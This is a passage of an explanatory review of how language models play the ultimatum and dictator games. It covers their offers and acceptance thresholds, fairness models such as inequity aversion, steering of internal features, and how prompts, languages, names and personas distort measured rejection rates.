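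By this measure, every model gives up a lot of money in some combinations. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, gives up 8 per cent against an AI and 60 per cent against a human. The DeepSeek model gives up everything when it advises a human who faces an AI, because it suggests offering 10 per cent, which is less than it would accept in the AI's place.

The results depend heavily on the estimated thresholds. For human responders, Araujo and Uhlig assume that everyone accepts 25 per cent and nobody accepts less. Real responders differ, and many would reject 25 per cent. Under the formula, a proposer who offers half loses a third of the maximum, even though an equal split probably earns more on average than an offer of 25 per cent.

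For AI responders, the forgone payoff is calculated using the same model's average threshold in the same version of the game, so an offer just below that average counts as a total loss. When GPT-5 mini advises a human who faces an AI, it suggests offering around 1 per cent and would itself accept slightly less than that on average. The forgone payoff is nevertheless 96 per cent, apparently because most individual offers fall just short of the average threshold. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted offers and thresholds in the same combination are identical, and its forgone payoff is 50 per cent.

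The criticism of GPT-5 mini's advice on human responders holds under any reasonable assumption. The model suggests offering another human about 3.5 per cent of $10, which almost everyone would reject. A proposer who plays the subgame-perfect equilibrium against people loses nearly all the money, so the model closest to the theory is far from maximising its user's earnings.

### Offers above half and the fear of rejection

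People seldom offer more than half, but Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B do so on average. Araujo and Uhlig call this the "altruistic mode". Each model had to write a rationale before giving its number, and the most common reason for a generous offer is the risk that rejection would leave the proposer with nothing, rather than altruism. Several rationales add that the responder's needs or threshold are unknown, so a large offer is the safe choice. In one, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI to be sure of some payoff. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig state this more strongly, writing that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

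The rationales vary in quality. Some include the false claim that the game is zero-sum, even though a rejection costs both players money. Others include a recommendation to play tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round. Some include the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, but this is true of any division, so it is no reason to make a generous offer.

Fear of rejection also poorly explains the models' high offers, because the same models would accept much less. At $10, with an AI on both sides, Llama 3.2 3B offers 68 per cent and would accept as little as about 23 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B offers about 92 per cent and would accept as little as 2 per cent. If these models predicted that other AIs would respond as they do, they could offer far less without risking rejection. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated rationale does not reliably show how it arrived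 at its offer.

A better test is to remove the possibility of rejection, as the dictator game does. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) did this with ten models, using instructions from a high-stakes experiment on people in northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times under each condition. The prompt included an instruction to respond as if human and an argument that a responder who wants money will accept anything, so the lowest offer earns the most. People who read these instructions offered only 19 per cent on average.

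| Model | Mean ultimatum offer | Offers more when rejection is possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Five of the ten models gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject, than in the ultimatum game, which fear of rejection cannot explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish the two games, but the study's instructions may be partly responsible. Both versions recommend the lowest offer, but only the ultimatum version adds a long argument that the responder will accept it, which could push ultimatum offers below dictator gifts.

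DeepSeek-R1 gives almost nothing as a dictator but sometimes makes substantial offers in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject. In one printed example of its reasoning, it cites findings that people reject low offers out of fairness and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 per cent. Its most common offer is still a single rupee, so a model can state the human findings without following them.

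Researchers can also change a model's generosity by altering its internal activity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gives away 46 per cent in the dictator game under a neutral prompt. They compared the model's internal activity under prompts that called it generous and prompts that called it selfish. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, they identified the features that differed and combined them into one direction. They then shifted the model's activity along that direction while it answered neutral prompts about other games.

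Pushing the model towards generosity raised both its offers and its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, and pushing it the other way lowered both. The same push hardly changed its answers to arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply inflate every number. A purely generous responder should accept lower offers, so the direction seems to have more to do with equal division than with kindness.

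This direction comes from a game in which offers can't be rejected, so the experiment shows that something other than calculating the risk of rejection can raise an ultimatum offer. A model's stated fear of rejection may therefore not be the cause of its offer. The fear may still matter, because the experiment used one small model and the offers in Araujo and Uhlig's study came from other models.

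Araujo and Uhlig suspect that generous offers come instead from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which people's ratings steer a model towards helpful and polite answers. This is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that stage, but they used only models already trained as assistants or reasoners. GPT-5 mini, also trained as an assistant, offers 7.5 per cent, so such training doesn't always lead to generous offers.

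### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study were small enough to run on a consumer laptop. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Their mean offers lie between 30 and 47 per cent, with none of the extremes that Araujo and Uhlig found. They forgo between 25 and 63 per cent of the feasible payoff, although offering an equal split is enough to forgo a third if the responder's acceptance threshold is 25 per cent.

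All five products offer 4 to 25 points more when the responder is human, and all five lower their thresholds as the sum grows. They also demand 11 to 26 points more when they act on behalf of a human. This contradicts the earlier study, in which five of the six models demanded less for a human than for themselves.

Gu attributes the narrower range to successive rounds of training on human feedback, which he thinks lead models to behave as if they were human. But the two studies also differ in the size of the models and in how people normally access them. A consumer product can include hidden instructions from its maker, and these could make different models give similar answers. The gap between ChatGPT's offers and GPT-5 mini's 7.5 per cent is large for two systems from one company, and the studies can't show whether the model, the date or the instructions caused it.

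There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Polachek and colleagues include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only as proposers, so their results contain no rejections. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests both roles, but on six older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Its players also receive a greedy, fair or selfless character, and a rejection leads to another round, up to a maximum of five. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

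## Rejection as a fairness norm, and whether language models copy it

A language model that rejects a low offer in a single anonymous game may be repeating a human fairness norm. To test this, researchers need to measure how strongly a responder objects to an unequal split, and to know what people object to. Economists' standard measure matches human acceptance thresholds well, but two experiments on people suggest that it misses part of what they care about.

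### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that people like money but dislike unequal payoffs. A player who gets x when the other player gets y has a utility of

x − d·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0).

The weight d measures how much the player minds getting less than the other, and g how much it minds getting more.

Suppose the players divide a sum of 1 and the proposer offers p, which is less than half. If the responder accepts, it gets p and the proposer gets 1 − p. The gap between them is 1 − 2p, so the responder's utility is p − d(1 − 2p). If the responder rejects, both get nothing, there is no gap, and its utility is 0. It therefore accepts when p is at least d(1 − 2p), which makes its acceptance threshold

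q = d/(1 + 2d).

With d = 1, the threshold is one third. An offer of 0.3 has a utility of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the responder rejects it. An offer of 0.4 has a utility of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the responder accepts it. With d = 0, the responder accepts any offer. As d grows, the threshold approaches one half without reaching it, so even a responder who hates being behind accepts an equal split. The weight g doesn't affect the response to a low offer, because the responder is never ahead.

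Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) report in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* that typical estimates of d for people lie between 0.6 and 1.0. These imply thresholds of 27 to 33 per cent, close to the 3 out of 10 that Fehr and Fischbacher's responders demanded when nobody could see their record.

In this theory, a responder demands the same share of $10 as of $10,000. People reject less often when the sum is larger, so a single value of d can't describe their behavior across all stakes.

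### Why estimates of d are unstable near one half

Researchers who know a responder's threshold can turn the formula round to estimate its inequity aversion:

d = q/(1 − 2q).

The denominator is the gap between the two players' shares at the threshold, and it shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches one half. Near one half, small differences in the threshold therefore produce very large differences in d.

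| Acceptance threshold | d | d if the threshold were one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 47% | 7.8 | 12 |
| 49% | 24.5 | No finite value |

The rows for 10 and 47 per cent correspond to Araujo and Uhlig's mean thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. These rows do not show that Mistral dislikes inequality sixty times as much as Llama.

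When a model's answers vary a lot, the estimate of d also depends heavily on whether the researcher averages before or after the conversion. For example, thresholds of 10 and 45 per cent correspond to d values of 0.125 and 4.5, which average 2.3, but the average threshold of 27.5 per cent corresponds to a d of only 0.6. A threshold above one half has no corresponding d, because a dislike of being behind is no reason to reject an offer that puts the responder ahead. Comparing models by their thresholds is therefore safer. The formula is more useful for working out what a responder with a given dislike of inequality should do in other games.

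### What people reject when rejecting achieves nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses its own share but the proposer keeps the rest, so rejecting widens the gap between them. If a responder puts weight d on being behind, accepting an offer of p gives it p − d(1 − 2p) and rejecting gives it −d(1 − p), so accepting is better by p(1 + d). It therefore has even more reason to accept than a responder who cares only about money.

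Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. These responders could not punish the proposer or reduce the inequality, and in the private version they could not even send a message. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that anger makes people disregard the immediate consequences, and that this tendency helps them in the long run because others come to see them as people who stick to their standards. On this view, the habit exists because it helps people's reputations, even though no reputation is at stake in the experiment.

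The comparison also shows that harm to the proposer matters. About half of the rejections disappear when the proposer no longer loses anything.

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) kept the payoffs the same and varied who chose the split. In one condition, the other player chose it and stood to gain from a low offer. In another, a random device chose it, but the other player still received the rest of the money. Responders would accept less from the random device. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no difference, because the gap between the two players' payoffs is the same in both conditions.

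People will reject an insulting offer even when doing so increases inequality, but they tolerate inequality that nobody chose. Both results are more consistent with a norm about how people should treat each other than with a dislike of unequal payoffs.

Using a computer as the proposer once seemed to be another way to remove the insult from a low offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people reacted less badly to low offers from a computer than to the same offers from a person. The usual explanation was that a computer has no intentions. Two experiments from 2025 found the opposite for modern AI. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a low offer from an AI system than from a human, and Dvorak and colleagues found that people raised their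 minimum acceptable offers when the proposer was a language model. One possible reason is that people now suspect a human of using the machine to avoid blame for a low offer. Dice are therefore now a better choice than a computer for an experimenter who wants to remove intent.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe add a moral motive, called universalization, to the dislike of earning less than the other player. Their players also consider what they would earn if the other player used the same strategy as they do. Players choose an offer and the lowest offer they will accept before they know which role they will have. If a player offers 2 out of 10 but demands at least 3, two players with that strategy would reject each other's offers and earn nothing.

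Let κ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on this imagined case, which leaves a weight of 1 − κ on the money it really gets. If utility is linear in money and the player offers at least as much as it demands, its threshold is

q = d/(1 − κ + 2d).

With d = 0.2 and no moral concern, the threshold is 14 per cent. Increasing moral concern to κ = 0.5 raises it to 22 per cent. But if d is zero, the threshold is zero at any level of moral concern, so Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe morality as an amplifier.

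The amplifying effect comes partly from the form of the utility function. The moral weight κ reduces the importance of the player's own money but not that of inequality, so inequality counts for relatively more. If κ reduced both in the same proportion, it would cancel out and the threshold would stay at 14 per cent.

The model does explain why some human responders with high thresholds give generously in the dictator game while others give nothing. In the model, the generous ones combine strong moral concern with a little spite, and the others are mainly spiteful. When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe applied estimates from an earlier experiment, 91 of its 96 participants fell in the region where players offer at least as much as they demand. However, the predicted thresholds were well below those found in other experiments. The model also has the same difficulty as Fehr and Schmidt's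 with the impunity game and the random device, because it accounts only for payoffs and not for the other player's intentions.

### What a copy of the norm would look like

If language models copy people, their acceptance rates should rise with the size of the offer, and their thresholds should be around 30 per cent. They should reject low offers even when rejecting cannot benefit them later. They should also respond to changes in the situation as people do, by accepting lower offers from a random device, sometimes rejecting offers in the impunity game, and rejecting more often after something that would put a person in a bad mood.

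Human writing includes both reports of experiments in which participants reject low offers and textbook accounts in which a rational responder accepts anything above zero. A model that rejects an offer of 1 out of 10 could be copying the participants, and one that accepts it could be copying the textbooks. Since copying could account for either choice, it explains a model's behavior only if the explanation specifies in advance which kind of text the model will follow.

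Predictions about changes are therefore more informative than a single threshold. The impunity game would be an especially good test because both money and inequity aversion are reasons to accept, so only a learned habit of rejecting insults would lead a model to reject. The experimenter would have to describe the game in an unfamiliar setting, since the model's training data may include the original results. The four studies below use neither the impunity game nor a random device, so they test the imitation account less directly.

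### An estimate from a model that accepts almost everything

Corazzini and colleagues estimated both of Fehr and Schmidt's weights for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The model played with sums from 2 to 10 units and could make only whole-number offers. The researchers repeated each case 100 times and defined the responder's threshold as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time.

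The threshold was close to 1 unit, so the model accepted almost any positive offer. Corazzini and colleagues nevertheless put d at 0.454, a little below the human range, and conclude that language models penalise unfairness, though less than people do.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the behaviour. A d of 0.454 implies a threshold of 24 per cent, so a responder with this value should reject both 1 and 2 out of 10. The problem probably comes from the small sums. When the players divide 4 units, the lowest positive offer is already a quarter of the total, and a responder who accepts it could have any d up to 0.5. When they divide 10, accepting a single unit means that d is at most 0.125. The model's decisions are thus compatible with no inequity aversion. Offers of a few cents from a larger sum would give a much more precise estimate of d.

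Corazzini and colleagues also estimate g, the dislike of being ahead, from the model's offers, and get 0.542, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for people. In people, d is usually larger than g, but in the model it is smaller. However, ultimatum offers are a poor measure of g, since fear of rejection also raises them. The model follows the human norm for proposers by offering generously, but it lacks the norm for responders, since it accepts almost any offer.

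### Sadness and disgust

People reject unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted, even when the feeling has nothing to do with the game. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models do the same. For sums from $5 to $15, they offered models every whole-dollar share below half and asked for a one-word answer, accept or reject.

The researchers induced emotions either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity. With either method, most models rejected more offers under induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral state. The main exception was Olmo3-7B-Instruct, whose rejections changed little or decreased.

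Tak and colleagues suggest that the agreement with people may reflect training data, because researchers have written so much about the ultimatum game and how emotions affect it. This guess is reasonable and fits the prompt method well. In their examples, a model told that it is afraid treats the fear as a premise and infers what a frightened person would do, which looks much like copying a known human result.

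But their other results suggest that models don't reproduce a human finding just because it is famous. The endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, is one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics. Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, with an average selling price of about $5 for objects that it would pay about $8 to buy. In another task, anger often made models recommend more welfare assistance, whereas it makes people recommend less.

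The experiment also used only offers below half, so it can't distinguish a stronger objection to unfairness from a greater readiness to reject any offer. The second explanation is plausible, because describing fear in the prompt made Qwen3-4B turn down every gamble with a possible loss. Adding equal and generous offers would show which explanation is right. If sadness makes a model reject those too, the model has learned to associate sadness with negative answers, and the fairness norm explains little of the effect.

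### Changing the model from the inside

The experiment on altruism in Llama 3.1 8B showed that a single internal direction shifts both the offers the model makes and the minimum offer it will accept. Similarly, a person who had absorbed a fairness norm would apply the same idea of an equal split when making offers and when responding to them.

The model gave away 49 per cent on average when the prompt described it as generous, and 22 per cent when the prompt described it as selfish. Zhang and colleagues identified 2,048 internal features that differed consistently between the two conditions, about one in 4,000 of those available. To test whether these features cause the behaviour, they copied the features' values from one condition into the other. Transferring only the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered the generous model's gifts by 10 percentage points. Transferring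 a similar number of features linked to quick judgements about feelings and stereotypes lowered them by 1 point.

They also looked at which words each feature makes more likely. Features tied to words about strategy, including fairness, strongly affected how much the model gave. Features tied to words about feelings had little effect, although nine in ten of them concerned negative feelings such as sadness and hatred. This is some evidence against the model's fairness coming from imitating resentment, but the test covered gifts, not acceptance thresholds.

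The word lists also suggest a simpler explanation. One of the fairness features promotes the words "split" and "50", and one of the selfish features promotes "zero" and "0". The model had to answer with a whole number out of 100 in both roles. Strengthening the fairness features and weakening the selfish ones could raise that number in any such task, whether it is a gift or a demand.

Zhang and colleagues checked for a general effect on numbers with three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But the correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, so a slight push towards 50 might not show. A better check is a task in which the model divides 100 and no other person is involved. They ran two such tasks, one about a risky investment and one about saving, but used them to explore whether social preferences are connected to risk and patience. An experimenter could also ask for the highest offer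 the responder would reject, or for its minimum in words. If the direction represents a norm, it should raise the demand in every format.

### Passing the norm on

Coletta and colleagues' responder shows most clearly that copying alone can produce rejection. This network learned from GPT-4's answers to reject low offers, although nothing in its training rewarded fairness. For each offer, the training adjusted the network until its probabilities of accepting and rejecting matched the proportions in GPT-4's answers.

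The trained responder's only input is the size of the offer, so it would reject the same offers from a random device, in the last round of a long game, or in an impunity game, where rejecting reduces only its own payoff. Some people also reject offers in the impunity game, but the trained responder would do so without anger or a reputation to protect. Unlike people, it would be no more likely to accept a low offer because chance produced it. A language model can be told who made the offer and why, so it could copy the norm in more detail. Varying these facts would test whether it has.

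GPT-4's answers were predictions about a person called Jerry, so they are only indirect evidence about its own norms. With only ten answers per offer, the standard error of an acceptance rate near 50 per cent is also large, at about 16 percentage points. Coletta and colleagues consider the result in line with human studies in which people often reject offers below 30 per cent, though their responder accepted most offers of 20 per cent. The experiment shows that a fairness norm can pass from human writing to a language model and then to a much simpler agent, but not how often models follow the norm when they make the decision themselves.

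### Pre-training and later tuning

Language models often don't follow the norm of rejecting unfair offers. Gemma-7B and GPT-5 mini accept almost any positive offer, and GPT-4 hardly ever rejected one in the last round of Guo's games. If models simply reproduced what most people do, results like these should be rare.

The imitation account is consistent with them if the two main stages of training have opposing effects. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text that includes accounts of people rejecting unfair offers. Developers then tune it to be helpful and, increasingly, to reason before it answers. Tuning for reasoning could favour the textbook answer. Tak and colleagues found that models followed expected value much more closely when they wrote out their thinking first, but the tests were gambles and other choices without a second player.

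Tuning for helpfulness could have a different effect, because developers who train a language model to be considerate and never vindictive might unintentionally produce a player with moral concern but no spite. In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, such a player makes generous offers and never rejects a positive one. Gemma-7B behaves this way, with average offers of 46 to 48 per cent when the prompt gave the players genders. This link to tuning is only a conjecture, and Mistral 7B, which on average demands almost half, does not fit it.

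Niszczota and Antoniou note that earlier research found no clear social norm for how responders should behave, whereas people agree that an equal split is the most appropriate. Pre-training on human writing could therefore also teach a model more consistently what to offer than what to reject.

To separate the two stages, researchers would have to compare a base model, which has only been pre-trained, with tuned versions of the same model. None of the four studies above does this. Tak and colleagues come closest, with two Olmo models that share a base but differ in later training. They name only the Instruct version as an exception to the effects of sadness and disgust. If the difference is real, later training can weaken or remove a human-like response. But the comparison concerns changes in mood, so it is weak evidence about rejection in a neutral state.

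A question that works for a tuned model may not work for a base model, which continues text and often ignores instructions. To compare the two fairly, researchers could give both the same unfinished story, as Aher and colleagues did. If the base model rejected low offers at human rates and the tuned version did not, pre-training would have supplied the norm and tuning would have suppressed it. If the base model's answers were unrelated to the size of the offer, any fairness in the tuned version would have to come from tuning.

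### Rejecting on someone else's behalf

People increasingly let language models act for them. Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments on whether people think a model should enforce fairness. In the first, 1,153 people from the United Kingdom judged splits in the dictator game. Only the second, with 1,505 people from the United States, concerned rejections.

Participants in the second experiment rated how socially appropriate it is to reject each possible offer out of 10. In one group both players were human, in another a language model acted for the responder, and in a third it acted for the proposer. Participants earned a bonus if a rating matched the most common answer in their group, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of, which may differ from their own views.

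Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to object when a model rejects an offer from a human, but they found no reliable difference, either overall or for any single offer after correcting for the number of tests. For offers of 0 to 3, rejections by a model scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, so mild disapproval remains possible but strong disapproval does not.

In Niszczota and Antoniou's data, people considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a human's only when the offer was 6 to 10 out of 10. The abstract states the finding without this restriction. For offers below half, which are the ones that matter for a fairness norm, the proposer's identity made no significant difference to how appropriate people considered rejection, even though in the dictator game they rated low splits by a model as less appropriate than the same splits by a human.

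Niszczota and Antoniou think people disapprove of generous offers when a model gives away too much of its user's money. The finding is still strange, because rejecting such an offer doesn't help the user. If the model offers 8 and the responder rejects, the user loses the remaining 2 as well. Participants may have seen the offer as a mistake that the responder shouldn't profit from, or they may have been condemning it without considering who would lose money if it were rejected.

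## How prompts and answer formats change rejection

A language model that has learned a fairness norm should reject the same offers regardless of how the question is worded. If translating the prompt or changing the answer format turns rejection into acceptance, the rejection is poor evidence of a norm.

### What counts as an artefact

A rejection rate is an artefact of prompting to the extent that it depends on features of the prompt that don't affect the payoffs, the players or the information. Such features include the wording of the rules, the language they are written in, and whether "reject" is listed before "accept". Lowering the offer changes the payoffs, and revealing that a random device chose the split changes the information, so a model that answers differently in those cases may be responding sensibly.

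The definition also helps with less obvious cases. Araujo and Uhlig's models set different thresholds when they acted for a human. That difference could be legitimate, because somebody else receives the money, and people may also bargain harder for a client than for themselves. But any part of the difference caused by the phrase "an economic problem" at the start of the advice prompt is an artefact. Putting the phrase in both prompts would show how much of the difference it causes.

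### Language

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired four older OpenAI and Anthropic models in every combination and ran 360 games per language in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The rules were always in English. For the three Indian languages, they added a line telling the model to speak and bargain only in that language, ending with "Negotiate accordingly." They repeated the experiment with two rewordings of this line, and again with the line written in the language itself.

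The table gives the acceptance rate, then the share of the money the two players received together. This share is calculated from their average payoffs, assuming a sum of 100 in every game.

| Language instruction | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% / 98% | 88% / 96% | 84% / 94% | 87% / 97% |
| First rewording | 93% / 98% | 88% / 98% | 78% / 93% | 70% / 97% |
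| Second rewording | 93% / 99% | 89% / 98% | 73% / 89% | 76% / 98% |
| In the language itself | 92% / 98% | 84% / 96% | 75% / 90% | 69% / 89% |

In the last row, acceptance is 92 per cent in English and 69 per cent in Punjabi. Acceptance is lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English in all four versions, which Sinha and colleagues take as evidence that the language affects acceptance rather than the phrasing. But the first rewording alone lowers acceptance in Punjabi from 87 to 70 per cent, far more than chance would explain. Acceptance in English hardly changes, but the English games had no language instruction, so there was apparently nothing in them to reword.

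The English games therefore differ from the others in more than language. "Negotiate accordingly" could easily prompt a model to imitate how it expects Punjabi speakers to bargain. A fairer comparison would also tell the models in the English games to bargain only in English and to "negotiate accordingly".

A more basic problem is that the payoffs do not match the acceptance rate. Under the rules, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so with 70 per cent acceptance they should receive at most 70 per cent of the money, but they received 97 per cent. Somebody must therefore have kept the money in most of the games recorded as failures. Perhaps the responder failed to write its acceptance in the required format, or the conversation stopped early, and the program left the sum with the proposer. Proposers' average earnings in Punjabi rose from 63 to 75 with the first rewording, which fits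 this explanation.

The money lost is therefore a better measure of real rejections. In Punjabi, the players lost about 3 per cent of the money under both the original instruction and the first rewording, so the 17-point drop in acceptance probably has little to do with fairness. With the instruction in Punjabi, they lost 11 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in English. Language still seems to have some effect, but a much smaller one than the acceptance rates suggest. The games could also last several turns, so even the real rejections may not match those in a single-turn game.

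Translating a prompt can also suggest to the model where the players live. People's rejection rates differ between countries, so a model that rejects more often in one language could be imitating the people who speak it. Sinha and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about real speakers. An experimenter could reduce the ambiguity by stating the players' nationality in every version, so that only the language changes.

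### Names and titles

Changing the players' titles, such as Mr or Ms, can affect acceptance as much as a large change in the offer. In Aher and colleagues' scenarios, text-davinci-002 predicted acceptance with an average probability of 60 per cent when a woman offered a man $2 out of $10, but only 20 per cent when a man offered a woman the same amount. An experimenter who used just one male and one female name could therefore have concluded either that the model usually accepts $2 or that it usually rejects it, depending on who made the offer.

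Pairs of names that made acceptance more likely for a $1 offer also made it more likely for offers of $2, $3 and $4, with correlations above 0.9.

A title gives information about the players, so the difference is not necessarily an artefact. Aher and colleagues note that it fits the "chivalry hypothesis" that men accept more readily from women, although experiments on people have had mixed results on gender differences. But if an experimenter adds names only to make the scenario read naturally, their effect is irrelevant to the question. The remedy is to average over many names, as Aher and colleagues did with 10,000 pairs that balanced men and women in both roles.

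### Personas

A persona prompt is meant to change how the model plays, so its effects are not strictly artefacts. They become misleading when a researcher attributes the persona's behaviour to the model itself.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, gave 17 open models five personalities based on the "dark factor", a psychological measure of people's tendency to pursue their own interests at others' expense. The personalities range from a mild one that puts fairness and cooperation first to a ruthless one that may enjoy other people's suffering. Each responder faced the same offer of €8 out of €40.

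The mildest characters accepted 69 per cent of the time, the middle ones 92 per cent and the darkest 75 per cent. This pattern makes sense if the models were acting out the descriptions. A fair-minded character has a reason to reject an unfair split, a cruel one may enjoy costing the proposer €32, and one in the middle has less of either motive. Rejections could therefore come from opposite personalities, and neither has to resemble how the model would act without a persona.

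Personality affected proposers more than responders. The share of proposers offering an equal split fell from 91 per cent for the mildest character to 17 per cent for the darkest. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less for responders because their incentives are clearer. However, the proposer's prompt includes a sample answer in which a low dark-factor score leads to the equal split, and the responder's prompt has no such sample. The sample could have shown proposers the expected connection, which would explain at least part of the difference.

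The models accepted 80 per cent of the time on average, almost the same as the human rate of 81 per cent. But individual models ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, and five accepted every time with every personality, so the similar averages don't mean that the models behave like people. It is also unclear how personality affected the human responders, because the paper describes people with darker personalities as accepting more often in some passages and rejecting more often in others.

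The baseline without a persona is no more reliable. The printed prompt for its responders is a question about which split they would propose. The program could convert answers of A or B into "accept" or "reject", so if the researchers used this prompt, a preference for an equal split might have counted as an acceptance. The number of observations suggests that the 80 per cent average includes the baseline, although the results for the five personalities come from a different prompt.

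Personas can bring a model closer to human averages. Kitadai's group reported in 2023 that language models struggle to reproduce human play in single ultimatum games. A later study, *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025), used 1,000 personas built from survey data on Americans. Each persona included one person's age, gender and scores on 21 measures of economic behaviour. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then responded to 1,000 offers from an experiment on people.

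Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100. With personas, they rejected more low offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer. Kitadai and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and human responses with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution has to shift to match another. Personas with all 21 measures reduced the gap by about 69 per cent for GPT-4o, 58 per cent for Claude and 24 per cent for Gemini. Personas with only six measures reduced Gemini's gap by 64 per cent.

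The design nearly guaranteed some of this improvement, because the measures include how much a person dislikes having less than others and how willing they are to punish, so a persona based on them nearly determines the answer. The experimenters also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Without a persona, the model almost always gives the same answer to a given offer, and its acceptance rate tends to jump from 0 to 100 per cent. Giving 1,000 players different descriptions could smooth this jump even if the descriptions had nothing to do with fairness. Testing personas with irrelevant details, such as hobbies, would show how much of the improvement comes from variety alone.

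The survey and the ultimatum game also involved different people, so the study can show that the simulated population resembles a human one, but not that any persona predicts the decisions of the person it was based on.

### Assigned beliefs and instructions to reason

Yadav and colleagues combined their greedy, fair and selfless characters with five ways of reasoning. The models either answered directly, thought step by step, or reasoned about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Reasoning about what others think and want is called theory of mind. Six models played 2,700 games in total, ten for each combination, and each game was about how to split $10.

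The players' characters mattered more than their reasoning methods. Two fair players always reached agreement, whichever model played them. The researchers scored rejections by how far the rejected share was from what they expected such a character to accept. Changing a player's character moved this score by up to 1.6, compared with at most 0.4 for changing the reasoning method. Most of the reasoning effects disappeared when the researchers allowed for dependence between the simulated games, although they still present theory of mind as an improvement in the abstract.

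Proposers given a greedy role chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening offers, but they kept only 60 to 64 per cent on average, less than the 70 per cent that Yadav and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that training for cooperation makes models play the role less greedily. This is possible, but the 70 per cent figure is their own estimate of greedy behaviour, and the study has no base model for comparison.

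A check on newer models, again with ten games per condition, gave less orderly results. When both players were greedy copies of GPT-5.2, the proposer kept only 47 to 48 per cent on average. With GPT-5.4 nano, a selfless proposer reached agreement with a greedy responder in as few as 30 per cent of games. A greedy responder has little reason to reject a selfless player's offer, so confusion about the roles or amounts is a more likely explanation than concern for fairness.

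If a model rejects unfair offers after being told to play a tough character, this shows that it can work out what such a character would do, but not that it is disposed to reject them itself. That ability is useful for simulating people, and giving several models the same character can reveal differences between them. Experimenters have to leave the character out to find out what a model does by default, and even then the model keeps whatever manner its developers trained into it as an assistant.

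### Yes or no, or a stated minimum

People reject more often when they state a minimum acceptable offer than when they answer yes or no to an offer, but it is unclear whether language models do the same. Corazzini and colleagues asked models for a decision on each offer, and Araujo and Uhlig asked for a minimum, but the two studies used different models and prompts. No study seems to have compared the two formats directly on the same model.

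Random answers also produce different rejection patterns under the two methods. A model that answers yes or no at random rejects half of all offers, whatever their size. If it instead names a minimum acceptable share at random, with every share between 0 and 1 equally likely, it rejects 80 per cent of offers of a fifth, half of equal splits and 20 per cent of offers of four fifths. The format produces this apparent sensitivity to fairness, much as the ordering rule did for Tomlin's simulated agents.

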